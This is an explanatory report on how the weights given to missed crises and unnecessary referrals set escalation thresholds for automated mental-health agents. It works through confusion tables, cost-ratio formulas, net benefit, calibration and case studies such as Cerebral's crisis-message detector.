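# Reward design for escalation from automated mental-health agents to human clinicians

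## What is an escalation, and in which two ways can it go wrong?

An automated mental-health agent is a computer program that talks with people about their distress without a clinician in the conversation. Some, such as Woebot and Wysa, are built for this purpose, but far more people take the same troubles to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes these chatbots as the default AI therapist for many people in crisis. Either kind of program will at some point talk with someone who may be close to suicide, and it then has to keep talking, bring in a human, or do both.

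Escalation is any step by which the agent moves a person from automated conversation towards human help. It becomes a handoff if a human clinician or counsellor takes over contact, but many escalations never reach that point. The system can err by failing to escalate when a person is in crisis (a missed escalation, or false negative) or by escalating when the person is not in crisis (an unnecessary referral, or false positive). Whoever trains or tunes the agent gives each error a weight, knowingly or not, and those weights determine how readily the agent escalates.

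Many people are affected, though nobody knows exactly how many. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the most recent official rate, estimating that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. WXXI News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* applied that rate to 900 million users and arrived at 1.35 million people a week. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) put the user count above one billion by September 2026, which would mean about 1.5 million people a week if the rate has not changed, but it may well have. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in how it measures them can shift the figures substantially. The people counted were identified by matching their messages to a definition, without a clinical examination.

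### The steps, from mildest to most intrusive

The mildest step is for an agent that picks up hints of suicidal thoughts to ask about them directly. A widely used training called QPR (Question, Persuade, Refer) teaches members of the public, or "gatekeepers", to ask whether someone is thinking of hurting themselves and has a plan, to persuade them to seek care, and to refer them to it. One person whom Saltz and Leibowicz consulted wondered whether chatbots should count as gatekeepers rather than as emergency services. Asking intrudes very little, and the answer is often the best evidence for choosing the next step.

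Next, the agent shows a crisis line number, such as 988 in the United States, or a link to a chat with a trained person. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, shows a banner that lists helplines by country. Its help pages also offer a digital safety plan, a short personal plan for getting through moments of suicidal thinking. Anthropic deliberately shows the banner in a wide range of cases, including fiction that centres on suicide or self-harm. This seems defensible, since a novelist can ignore the banner.

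Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts before she died by suicide in February 2025. The chatbot recommended professional help and the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she ever contacted the line, according to WXXI News. Her therapist did not know that she was suicidal. In this report's terms, an escalation took place, but no handoff is known to have followed.

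A service with its own clinical staff can go further and alert a clinician, who reads the conversation and phones the person without waiting for them to act first. Even this becomes a handoff only if the person answers, so services need to know their reach rate, the share of escalated people with whom a human makes contact.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one procedure for alerting a relative or friend. An adult user nominates another adult, who must accept within a week. If automated monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then assesses the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. The contact receives a message only if the reviewers share the concern. The message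 is brief and gives the general reason for the alert, but doesn't include the chat. For teenagers with linked accounts, the alert goes to a parent or guardian.

The most intrusive step is a welfare check, in which police officers or a county's mobile crisis team visit the person to see whether they are safe. Crisis hotlines sometimes call the police when they judge the danger imminent, and The Decoder's *OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT for teens* describes a warning system that can alert emergency services if necessary. Saltz and Leibowicz note that some people avoid helplines because they fear a call will end in an involuntary psychiatric hold.

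Asking a question or showing a phone number leaves the person to decide what happens next, whereas a clinician's call, a message to a friend or a police visit involves someone else, sometimes with consent given in advance and sometimes without any. A mistaken banner and a mistaken police visit are both unnecessary referrals, but few people would consider them equally bad. The cost ratio, which is the number of unnecessary referrals that a designer judges as bad as one missed escalation (for example, 20 to 1), therefore means little until the designer specifies the step.

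### Suicidal ideation and the tools that screen for it

Clinicians distinguish passive from active suicidal ideation. A person with passive ideation wishes to be dead, or not to exist, without intending to act on it. Active ideation means thoughts of killing oneself, with or without a method or a plan. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal et al., 2025) gives "I wish I didn't exist" as an example of passive ideation and "I've thought about how to kill myself" as an example of active ideation. It puts self-harm without any wish to die in a separate category, although people who injure themselves are also at higher risk of suicide later.

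Suicide risk extends beyond ideation to intent, preparation and attempt, and people do not move through these in a fixed order. They move towards crisis and back, sometimes within a single conversation, as Saltz and Leibowicz point out. They also do not always speak plainly, and a mention of being a burden on others or feeling cut off from them may be the only sign. The strongest predictor of suicide is past behaviour, especially earlier attempts and self-harm, but most AI systems have no access to that history.

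Three short instruments with questions about all this recur in research on automated systems. The PHQ-9 is a nine-item depression questionnaire that patients fill in themselves. In item 9, they report how often over the past two weeks they have been bothered by thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Services commonly treat any answer above 0 as positive. Because the item combines passive ideation with thoughts of self-harm, a positive answer is a reason to ask more but does not establish a crisis.

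Researchers at the US National Institute of Mental Health first developed the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ) for young patients in emergency departments. Staff ask four yes-or-no questions: whether the person has recently wished to be dead, has felt that they or their family would be better off if they were dead, has had thoughts of suicide in the past week, and has ever attempted suicide. If the person answers yes to any of them, staff ask a fifth question, whether they are having thoughts of suicide right now. Staff use this answer to distinguish an emergency from a case that needs a fuller assessment, but not immediately.

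Providers mainly use the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, or Columbia scale, as a common language for grading how serious a suicide risk is. Its screening version starts with the wish to be dead and general thoughts of suicide, moves on to method, intent and a worked-out plan, and ends with behaviour such as preparations or an attempt.

None of these tools can predict who will die. Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four would die by suicide within the next couple of years. In the general population, serious thoughts of suicide are several hundred times as common as deaths by suicide. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 5.2% of American adults reported such thoughts, against 14.2 suicide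 deaths per 100,000 people in 2022.

"Crisis" has to describe the person's state at the time, not what happened afterwards. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues define it as an acute, time-sensitive state of severe distress or elevated risk that may require urgent support. By that definition, failing to escalate someone in crisis is a miss even if the person survives without help. But the definition's boundary is unclear. When a clinician calls someone who wishes not to exist, the call is a success if the service counts passive ideation as crisis and an unnecessary referral if it doesn't. Two services can therefore report quite different accuracy for the same system.

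### Counting the errors

Suppose that an agent holds 100,000 conversations and that the person is in crisis in 500 of them. Two numbers describe how well the system tells them apart. Sensitivity is the share of true crises that it flags, here 95%. Specificity is the share of non-crises that it leaves unflagged, here 97%. Both sound excellent. If the system escalates every conversation that it flags, the outcome is this:

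| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 475 | 2,985 | 3,460 |
| Not escalated | 25 | 96,515 | 96,540 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

The system flags 475 crises and misses 25. It also makes 2,985 unnecessary referrals, which is 3% of the 99,500 people who were not in crisis. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged cases that are true crises, is 475 out of 3,460, or about 14%. A clinician reviewing the flagged cases will see roughly six people who were not in crisis for each one who was.

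The PPV is low because crises are rare. For every person in crisis there are 199 who are not, so even a small false-positive rate produces more false alarms than correct flags. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the system's PPV would rise to 78% in a clinic where one patient in ten is in crisis, and fall to about 4.5% at a crisis rate of 0.15%, which is OpenAI's estimate for suicidal planning or intent. At the original rate of 500 in 100,000, a designer who wanted half of the flags to be right, without losing any sensitivity, would need a specificity of about 99.5%. OpenAI accepts that it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations.

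A system with a PPV of 14% can still be useful. A flagged person is about 27 times as likely to be in crisis as a person picked at random from the 100,000, and only about one in 3,900 of the people it did not flag was in crisis. Whether 2,985 unnecessary referrals are tolerable depends on the steps each one involves.

Neither sensitivity nor specificity means much alone. Elbarbary and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, read descriptions of veterans at different levels of risk and recommended hospital for all of them. A system like that has perfect sensitivity but a specificity of zero.

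An escalation can also be missed for reasons other than a misread conversation. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* in October 2026, testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked teen accounts, and no alert reached the linked parent accounts. OpenAI replied, in The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, that alerts can take hours to become active after linking, and that much of the testing may have finished before then. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert. Even if OpenAI's explanation is right, the system would have missed an escalation for a real teenager at risk in those first hours, however well the model understood the messages.

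### Thresholds, policies and rewards

Many detection systems are classifiers, models that here take in a text and estimate the probability that the person is in crisis. The system escalates when that probability is above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more crises but also refers more people who are not in crisis. Suppose a lower threshold gave the system in the example a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 90%. It would find 20 more crises and make 6,965 more unnecessary referrals, close to 350 for each extra crisis found. Whether that trade is worth making depends on how many times worse a missed crisis is than an unnecessary referral, and a short formula converts that ratio into a threshold.

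With a fixed classifier, the threshold is a visible setting that an engineer can change in an afternoon without retraining anything. Before the change goes live, the engineer can count both kinds of error again on old conversations. Anthropic's crisis banner follows this general pattern. A small separate model scans the conversation, and a positive result brings up the banner regardless of what Claude is writing.

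Anthropic, by contrast, shapes Claude's replies partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, receives scores for them, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. The reward function is the rule that assigns the scores. Anthropic's scoring draws on people's stated preferences between answers and on material that reflects the company's view of how Claude should behave. This training produces a policy, which is the agent's overall tendency to act in certain ways in each situation.

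An agent trained in this way behaves as though it had a threshold for escalating, but developers can't look it up. They can find it only by testing the agent on many cases, and to move it they generally have to change the instructions or the rewards and test again. But the agent is more flexible than a simple classifier, which judges the text in front of it, because it can ask a question first and escalate two messages later based on the answer. This is useful because, as OpenAI observes, the signs of risk may be scattered across many otherwise ordinary messages.

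The flexibility makes the reward function harder to get right. The best-scoring policy is to refer everybody if the function penalizes only missed crises, and to refer nobody if it penalizes only unnecessary referrals.

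## How does a price on each error become a threshold?

When both errors carry a price, the best policy lies between referring everybody and referring nobody, and a few lines of algebra locate it. Take a person who is in crisis with probability p. Escalating is a mistake if the person is not in crisis, which has probability 1 − p. If an unnecessary referral costs C_FP (FP for false positive), escalating costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average. Not escalating is a mistake if the person is in crisis. If a missed escalation costs C_FN, not escalating costs p × C_FN on average. Escalation is the cheaper choice when

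(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

and solving for p gives

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the threshold. The units cancel, so only the cost ratio matters. If a missed crisis counts 20 times as much as an unnecessary escalation, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%, so the system should escalate someone who has a 95% chance of not being in crisis. Similarly, Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, notes that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

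This version gives no penalty for a correct referral, although a referral takes the same amount of the clinician's time whether or not the person is in crisis. To count that time, a designer can set a penalty of k for every referral and M for every missed crisis. If the probability of a crisis is p, escalating always incurs k and not escalating incurs p × M on average, so the system should escalate when p > k / M. If M is 20 times k, the threshold is 5%. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) use this model in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* and trace it back to 1922.

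Both rules are special cases of a formula that Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, give for any four costs, one for each cell of the table of outcomes:

threshold = (C_FP − C_TN) / (C_FP + C_FN − C_TP − C_TN).

Setting the costs of the two correct decisions (C_TP for a crisis caught, C_TN for a non-crisis left alone) to zero gives the first rule. Setting C_TP and C_FP both to k gives the second. The thresholds differ because a correct referral under the second rule still costs k, so it saves only M − k compared with a miss. A ratio of 20 to 1 under the second rule therefore gives the same threshold as 19 to 1 under the first.

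| Cost ratio | Threshold if only unnecessary referrals cost something | Threshold if every referral costs something |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 16.7% | 20% |
| 20 to 1 | 4.8% | 5% |
| 100 to 1 | 0.99% | 1% |

The choice of rule hardly affects the threshold at high ratios, but raising the ratio from 5:1 to 100:1 lowers the threshold by a factor of about 17.

A designer can also easily count the same harm twice. Suppose a reward function subtracts 20 points for a missed crisis and 1 for an unnecessary referral and, as an extra incentive, adds 20 for a caught crisis. The gap between catching a crisis and missing it is then 40 points, so the threshold is 1/41, or 2.4%, even though the designer may think of the ratio as 20 to 1. Elkan found a similar mistake in a well-known dataset on bank loans and recommended measuring every outcome from the same baseline, the situation before the decision.

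### Net benefit

The same price can grade a whole system. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain a measure called net benefit:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / number of people,

where t is the threshold. The fraction t / (1 − t) is the odds at the threshold, which at 20 to 1 is exactly 1/20. Vickers and colleagues compare it to an exchange rate: it converts false positives into the currency of true positives, so that one can subtract them. The result needs comparing with two policies that require no model at all, escalating everybody and escalating nobody. The second always scores zero.

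In the earlier example, the system with 95% sensitivity and 97% specificity found 475 crises and made 2,985 unnecessary referrals. At 20 to 1, its net benefit is 475 − 2,985/20, or about 326 per 100,000 conversations. That is as good as finding 326 crises with no false alarms. The system with the lower threshold (99% sensitivity and 90% specificity) found 495 crises and made 9,950 unnecessary referrals. Its net benefit is 495 − 9,950/20, which is slightly below zero, so at this ratio it is marginally worse than never escalating anyone.

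| Cost ratio | 95% sensitivity, 97% specificity | 99% sensitivity, 90% specificity | Escalate everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | −122 | −1,495 | −19,400 |
| 20 to 1 | 326 | −3 | −4,475 |
| 100 to 1 | 445 | 396 | −495 |
| 500 to 1 | 469 | 475 | 301 |

(Net benefit per 100,000 conversations, in true positives.)

At a ratio of 5 to 1, even the first system does more harm than good, because it makes more than six unnecessary referrals for each crisis it finds. A designer using that ratio would raise the threshold rather than abandon the model. The more sensitive setting is better only above about 350 to 1, because it makes about 350 more referrals for each extra crisis it finds. People who disagree about the ratio can still use such a table, because one system may be best at every ratio any of them would defend. A decision curve shows the same comparison as a graph of net benefit against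 the threshold.

### The prices inside accuracy and F1

A team that never discusses the ratio still sets one when it chooses a metric to optimize. Accuracy, the share of cases classified correctly, counts every error equally, so it sets the ratio at 1 to 1 and the threshold at 50%. In the example, a system that escalates nobody is 99.5% accurate, while the one that finds 475 of the 500 crises is 97.0% accurate. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. They found that accuracy was the most common metric for two-way classifiers at two of the conferences, appearing in more than half of such papers. At the third, a health conference, the preferred metric was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

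Some teams instead give sensitivity and specificity equal weight by maximizing their sum. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) note in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that this amounts to setting the threshold at the overall crisis rate. With 500 crises in 100,000 conversations, the threshold would be 0.5%, which treats a missed crisis as 199 times as bad as an unnecessary escalation.

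The price implied by F1 is harder to see. F1 is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity, and researchers like it for rare events because it ignores the large number of correctly unflagged cases. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that if the probabilities are calibrated (match observed frequencies), the threshold that maximizes F1 is half of the best F1 the classifier can reach. A classifier whose best F1 is 0.8 therefore gets a threshold of 40%, which is a price of 1.5 to 1. One whose best F1 is 0.2 gets a threshold of 10%, or 9 to 1. The price of a missed crisis therefore depends on how good the classifier is, not on how bad it is to miss one. A classifier would need a best F1 below 0.1 to reach a price of 20 to 1.

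Research on suicide risk still reports F1 scores. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) compares prompted language models with commercial moderation filters at sorting texts by level of risk. The best F1 was 0.324 for suicidal ideation and 0.725 for suicide attempts. These scores did not come from calibrated classifiers tuned for F1. If they had, the implied price of a miss relative to a false alarm would be about 5 to 1 for ideation and less than 2 to 1 for attempts, the reverse of the order a designer would choose.

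Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 performance measures against two criteria. A measure should give its best expected score to the correct probabilities, and it should either be purely statistical or properly account for the costs of errors. Only F1 failed both. They also corrected an ovarian cancer model whose probabilities were too low, and nearly all the summary measures of classification, including accuracy and F1, got worse. They recommend net benefit for judging whether a model helps with decisions.

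### The Cerebral detector

Cerebral, an American company that provides mental health care online, is an early and unusually well-documented example of openly setting a price on errors. Its patients could message their care team about anything from appointments to medication, and some used the channel during a crisis. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes the detector the company built to find crisis messages.

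The team asked six people, a mix of clinicians, business leaders and data scientists, how many false alarms they would be willing to review by hand to avoid missing one real crisis message. After discussing their answers, the group settled on a ratio of 20 to 1. The team used this ratio both to tune the model and to choose the threshold.

It is a good question because people can answer it without knowing any probability theory, but their answer covers only one kind of false alarm. At Cerebral, a false alarm meant that a crisis specialist read a message that did not need reading. The six were not weighing an unwanted phone call or a police visit, and the paper mentions no patients among them. Six other people might also have given a different number. Van Calster and colleagues report that when clinicians from several countries discussed thresholds for the ovarian cancer model, their answers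 ranged from 5% to 40%, or from 19 to 1 down to 1.5 to 1. Wynants and colleagues suggest asking people for the lowest and highest number of false positives they would tolerate, then testing the model over the whole range. This seems better than a single agreed figure, which hides how much people disagreed. How much the two errors harm the patient is a separate question with its own evidence.

Many health systems don't state a price for each error. *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data* (Coley, Liao and colleagues, 2023), a study with seven health systems on predicting suicide after outpatient visits, reports that leaders choose among cut-offs such as the top 1% or top 5% of risk scores. They consider accuracy, how well the intervention works and how many patients their staff can handle. The cut-off still implies a price, which anyone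 can work out from the estimated risk of the lowest-scoring patient it includes.

Cerebral's detector had two stages. A filter first selected messages that contained at least one of 275 words and phrases, such as "hopelessness". A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, then used the words and short phrases in each selected message to estimate the probability of a crisis. Crises included suicidal thoughts, self-harm, thoughts of killing someone else and domestic violence, as well as ambiguous messages such as "I need help". Every ten minutes, the system posted new suspected crises to a chat channel, where specialists read them and marked whether each had been flagged correctly.

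In October 2022 the system processed 102,471 patient messages, of which 9,795 passed the filter. Among those, sensitivity was 97.5%, specificity 97.0% and PPV 66%, so specialists saw about one false alarm for every two real crises. They had said they would accept 20 false alarms per real crisis. The actual rate was far lower because that ratio applies to the least likely message the system still flags, and most flagged messages were well above that threshold.

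The median time from a patient sending a message to a specialist triaging it ranged from 8 to 13 minutes, depending on the day. Most of that was system delay, as specialists typically handled a message within a minute. Before the detector, responses took over nine hours on average, according to an internal analysis. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a few very long waits raise an average much more than a median, though this could hardly explain the whole difference. There was also no control group, and the 8 to 13 minutes cover only the time to triage, which could come before anyone had spoken to the patient.

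The sensitivity figure covers only messages that passed the filter, and the paper gives two different counts of the crises that did not. One table lists 28 among the 92,676 messages screened out, but the failure analysis mentions four, including one with the phrase "tired of being alive". The model caught 516 of the 529 crises that reached it. Adding four filtered-out crises gives the whole system a sensitivity of 516/533, or 97%, with 17 crises missed. Adding 28 gives 516/557, or 93%, with 41 missed. The paper's overall crisis rate of 0.55% fits the higher count slightly better, while its figure for the filter's own sensitivity, 99.3%, fits the lower one. Both counts leave out any filtered-out crisis that staff did not eventually notice by other means.

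The team counts one missed message as being as bad as 20 false alarms. If the estimate of 28 missed messages is right, changing the filter to catch them would have been worth up to 560 more false alarms over the month, about twice as many as the system produced.

### When the probabilities are wrong

In a calibrated model, counting a false negative as 20 times as bad as a false positive gives a threshold of 0.048, which is the number Swaminathan and colleagues report. But they say they used a threshold of 0.01, which in a calibrated model would imply a ratio of 99 to 1, about five times the ratio the six stakeholders had agreed on.

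The gap probably arose because the model was not calibrated. A model is calibrated if, among all the messages to which it gives a probability of 5%, about 5% really are crises. The threshold formula requires calibration because it compares a price with a probability, and a score that only ranks messages correctly is not a probability. Good ranking does not guarantee calibration. Vickers and colleagues give the example of dividing every prediction by ten, which leaves the AUC unchanged but turns a 40% risk into a 4% one. Yet Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, find that research on suicide prediction has almost entirely overlooked calibration.

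Cerebral trained on unrepresentative data because random sampling found too few crises. When the team labelled 596 random messages that had passed the filter, only 17 were crises. To get more, it labelled messages that patients in a log of known crises had written in the seven days before the crisis. Crises made up 32% of the final set of 1,202 messages, but only 5.4% of the messages that reached the model in live use. A model trained on the enriched set therefore produces probabilities that are too high.

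Elkan gives the correction for the simplest case, where only the crisis rate differs between training and use. It multiplies the odds of each prediction by the odds of a crisis in live use and divides by the odds of a crisis in the training set. With Cerebral's figures, this divides the predicted odds by about eight. A score of 0.048 would then mean a true probability of about 0.6%, and using it as the cut-off would treat a missed crisis as roughly 160 times as bad as a false alarm. A score of 0.01 would mean a probability of about one in 800. To get the 20 to 1 ratio that the stakeholders wanted, the team would have had to set the cut-off on the uncorrected scores at about 0.29. Enriching the training set with crises is therefore a reason to raise the cut-off, but the reported cut-off is lower than the one the formula gives.

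These corrected numbers are only illustrative, because the training set differed from live use in more than its crisis rate. Its non-crisis messages often came from people a few days away from a crisis, so they were harder to tell apart from crisis messages than a note about an appointment would be. The measured error was smaller than the correction predicts. In live use, the predicted odds were about four times too high on average, and according to the paper, most of the overestimation was in scores between 0.1 and 0.5. On that evidence, a cut-off of 0.01 implied that a missed crisis was somewhere between 99 and several hundred times as bad as a false alarm.

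The paper also reports that non-crisis messages in live use had a median score of 0.019, with a quarter of them above 0.069. A threshold of 0.01 would have flagged more than half of these messages, giving a specificity below 50% instead of 97%. The published figures therefore cannot all describe the same system. The scores may have come from a different version of the model, since the team retrained it before launch. Either way, it would be unwise to copy 0.01 as a threshold that worked.

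Swaminathan and colleagues acknowledge the risk of miscalibration but reply that inflated probabilities cause extra false alarms rather than extra misses, which they consider acceptable given the 20 to 1 preference. This is a fair defence of their detector, because a false alarm took only a few seconds of a specialist's time. It would not hold for a system that calls relatives or sends the police. It also means accepting that the ratio the stakeholders chose no longer determined how the system traded misses against false alarms.

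Training on artificially balanced data is common. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) tested its effects in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*. They trained models to detect ovarian cancer in a group where 20% of the tumours were malignant, using the original data and then data balanced by each of three standard methods. The models trained on balanced data ranked patients no better and strongly overestimated the risk. They caught more cancers at the default cut-off of 50%, but lowering the original model's cut-off also caught more. At thresholds of 30% and above, the balanced models had a negative net benefit.

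Balancing the training data is another way to set how much weight missed crises get relative to false alarms. By Elkan's theorem, discarding 19 of every 20 non-crisis messages before training and then using a threshold of 50% gives the same decisions as training on everything and using a threshold of 4.8%. A team that balances its data and also lowers its threshold therefore applies the extra weight twice. Elkan recommends training on the data as it is and putting the weight in the threshold, where people can see it.

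When crises are too rare for that to be practical, weighting can undo the enrichment. Kessler, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization*, studied American veterans, among whom about three in every 1,000 psychiatric hospital stays were followed by suicide within a year of discharge. They kept every suicide and only a sample of the other patients, then restored the true proportions by weighting each person by the inverse of their chance of selection. A patient with a one-in-fifty chance, for example, would count fifty times.

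### Detectors built on language models

Newer detectors process text with neural networks instead of counting words. According to the review *Large language models in adolescent suicide prevention*, the most developed work on crisis chats trains a classifier on the output of an encoder, a network that converts a passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Systems that ask a large language model for a judgement are more recent. An encoder-based classifier still produces a score that a team can calibrate and cut at a threshold, but the threshold takes a less familiar form when a language model makes the judgement.

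Ash, a mental health chatbot from the company Slingshot AI, uses both an encoder classifier and a language model. The classifier monitors live conversations, and the language model later reviews samples of them to find what the classifier missed. In *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), a study largely by the company's own staff, the language model judged each conversation four times. In September 2025, one positive vote was enough to flag a conversation. By December, it took three. The vote count works as a threshold, but three votes out of four do not mean a probability of 75%. In a random sample of 600 conversations, 11 reached three votes, and clinicians confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six of them, a PPV of 55%.

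The move from one vote to three can still be judged against these thresholds. In September, 318 conversations had received only one or two votes, and the review confirmed none in which Ash had failed to offer crisis resources to someone who needed them. The true rate could still be as high as 0.94%, which is well under the 4.8% threshold for 20 to 1 and just under the threshold for 100 to 1. Dropping those conversations from the audit was therefore sound if a miss is considered as bad as up to about 100 unnecessary reviews. The data can't show whether it was sound at higher ratios.

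Other services have no number to adjust. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes a study of the wellbeing chatbot Sona. After each conversation, the language model Claude Opus 4.7 read the full transcript and was instructed to raise an alert if it contained evidence of suicidal thoughts, of current or imminent self-harm, or of imminent harm to others. The paper gives no probability and no cost ratio, so the relative weight of missed crises and false alarms is implicit in the wording, and "evidence of" is a fairly low bar. A team can still estimate that weight by running a stricter and a looser instruction over the same past conversations and having clinicians label the ones that only the looser instruction flags. If those are 60 false alarms and two crises, the looser wording is worth adopting only if the team considers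 a missed crisis at least 30 times as bad as an unnecessary referral.

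## What do a missed crisis and an unnecessary referral cost the person?

Many escalations are visible to the person, who then bears part of the burden of a false alarm. Arguments for a very low threshold often assume instead that every false alarm does as little harm as one at Cerebral, where somebody took a second look and the patient need never have known about it. The harm from a missed escalation also needs careful estimation, because it includes only what the escalation would have prevented.

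### The case for a very low threshold

A missed crisis can end in death, while an unnecessary phone call takes perhaps twenty minutes of the person's time. If calls prevent even a small share of deaths, a great many unnecessary calls are worth making.

Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, simulated the lives of American adults with a primary care doctor to estimate how accurate a prediction tool must be to be cost-effective. The tool flags some patients, a doctor assesses each of them at a cost of $76, and the patients are then offered one of two treatments. The cheaper treatment is a safety plan followed by an average of 3.7 phone calls over six months. The more expensive one is about twelve sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). The team took the effect of each treatment from earlier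 reviews of randomized trials, and counted a programme as cost-effective if it cost $150,000 or less for each year of life in full health gained.

| | Follow-up calls | CBT |
|---|---|---|
| Annual health care cost per person | $96 | $1,088 |
| Risk of a suicide attempt, relative to no treatment | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| PPV needed when predicting attempts | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| PPV needed when predicting deaths | 0.07% | 0.2% |

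A true positive here is someone who would attempt suicide, or die by it, within a year. That is different from being in crisis now, so these percentages can't be compared with Cerebral's PPV of 66%, but they are still very low. Follow-up calls are worth their cost even if 99 of every 100 flagged patients would not have attempted suicide within the year. Ross and colleagues point out that doctors accept similar odds with blood thinners, which American guidelines recommend offering to patients with an irregular heartbeat once their annual risk of stroke exceeds 0.6% to 2%.

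The implied cost ratio depends heavily on the event the tool predicts. The model includes the cost of every referral, needed or not, so a break-even PPV of 0.79% (unrounded) means that catching one future attempt is worth about 127 referrals. With the same programme and costs, catching one future death is worth about 1,400. These ratios don't conflict, because they refer to different events.

At a specificity of 95%, a model needs a sensitivity of at least 17% to justify follow-up calls and 36% to justify CBT. Ross and colleagues list three published models with sensitivities of 26%, 33% and 48%. All three meet the threshold for calls, but only the last meets the threshold for CBT.

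### What the model leaves out

The main version of this model counts only health care spending, so an unnecessary referral costs the patient nothing. A broader version adds the patient's time, valued at $36 for the assessment and calls together. Ross and colleagues had no data from primary care on whether such programmes increase stigma or do other harm, so they assumed no extra harms or benefits.

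Even a small harm to patients would raise the required PPV considerably. The required PPV rises in proportion to the cost per flagged person, which is $172 for the assessment and the calls. If the process also did the average patient harm worth $1,000, the required PPV would rise from 0.8% to about 5.4%. At $150,000 per healthy year, $1,000 is the value of about two and a half days of healthy life. A frightening phone call, or a week of worrying about what is now in one's medical record, could plausibly do that much harm. Nobody has shown that the average patient loses that much, but the case for a very low threshold depends on the loss being smaller.

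The benefit is uncertain as well. The reviews behind the model mostly covered emergency department patients, often after an attempt. Ross and colleagues warned that there was no evidence yet for outpatients identified by a health system, and pointed to a trial then under way.

*Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022) reported the results a year later. Four American health systems randomly assigned 18,882 outpatients who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts on a routine questionnaire to one of three groups. One group received usual care. The second was also offered care management, in which staff reached out to assess risk and help with follow-up care. The third was offered brief online training in four coping skills, such as mindfulness and paced breathing. Staff delivered both programmes mainly through online messages.

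Neither programme reduced self-harm. Over 18 months, 162 people in usual care harmed themselves, compared with 172 of those offered care management and 206 of those offered skills training. The difference between care management and usual care could easily be due to chance. The rate of self-harm was 29% higher among people offered skills training than in usual care, with a confidence interval from 2% to 64% higher.

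According to the protocol, *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, the researchers assigned patients automatically before offering them anything, so the comparison includes people who ignored the messages. Of those offered care management, 31% actively engaged with it, and of those offered skills training, 39% did. The trial is therefore a fairly good guide to what happens when a system offers help to people who did not ask for it, but a weaker guide to phone calls, which it did not test. Still, the confidence interval for care management just excludes a benefit as large as the one Ross and colleagues assumed for calls.

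All of these patients had reported frequent suicidal thoughts, so they were not false alarms in the usual sense. The harm from skills training, if it is real, fell on people whom the screening had correctly identified. Psychiatric News' *Two Low-Intensity Outreach Programs Fail to Reduce Self-Harm Risk, Study Finds* (2022) reports that Gregory Simon, who led the trial, and his colleagues wrote that the findings do not argue against systematic efforts to identify and address suicide risk. That seems right, because the trial tested two responses and not the detection that preceded them. But a detection threshold is justified only by the response that follows. In the model by Ross and colleagues, halving the effect of the calls doubles the required PPV. Their source for that effect gives a confidence interval of a 29% to a 3% reduction in attempts. At 3%, the required PPV would be about 4.5%,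 and if a response has no effect or does harm, no threshold can justify it.

### How much of the outcome does a miss cause?

Suppose a system misses 100 people who will each attempt suicide within a year. On the model's figures, follow-up calls would have prevented 17 of those attempts. About 9% of attempts in the model are fatal, so the calls would have prevented one or two deaths. CBT would have prevented about 48 attempts and four deaths, allowing for the one person in ten who declines it. If clinicians reached only half of the people they phoned, the benefit of the calls would halve.

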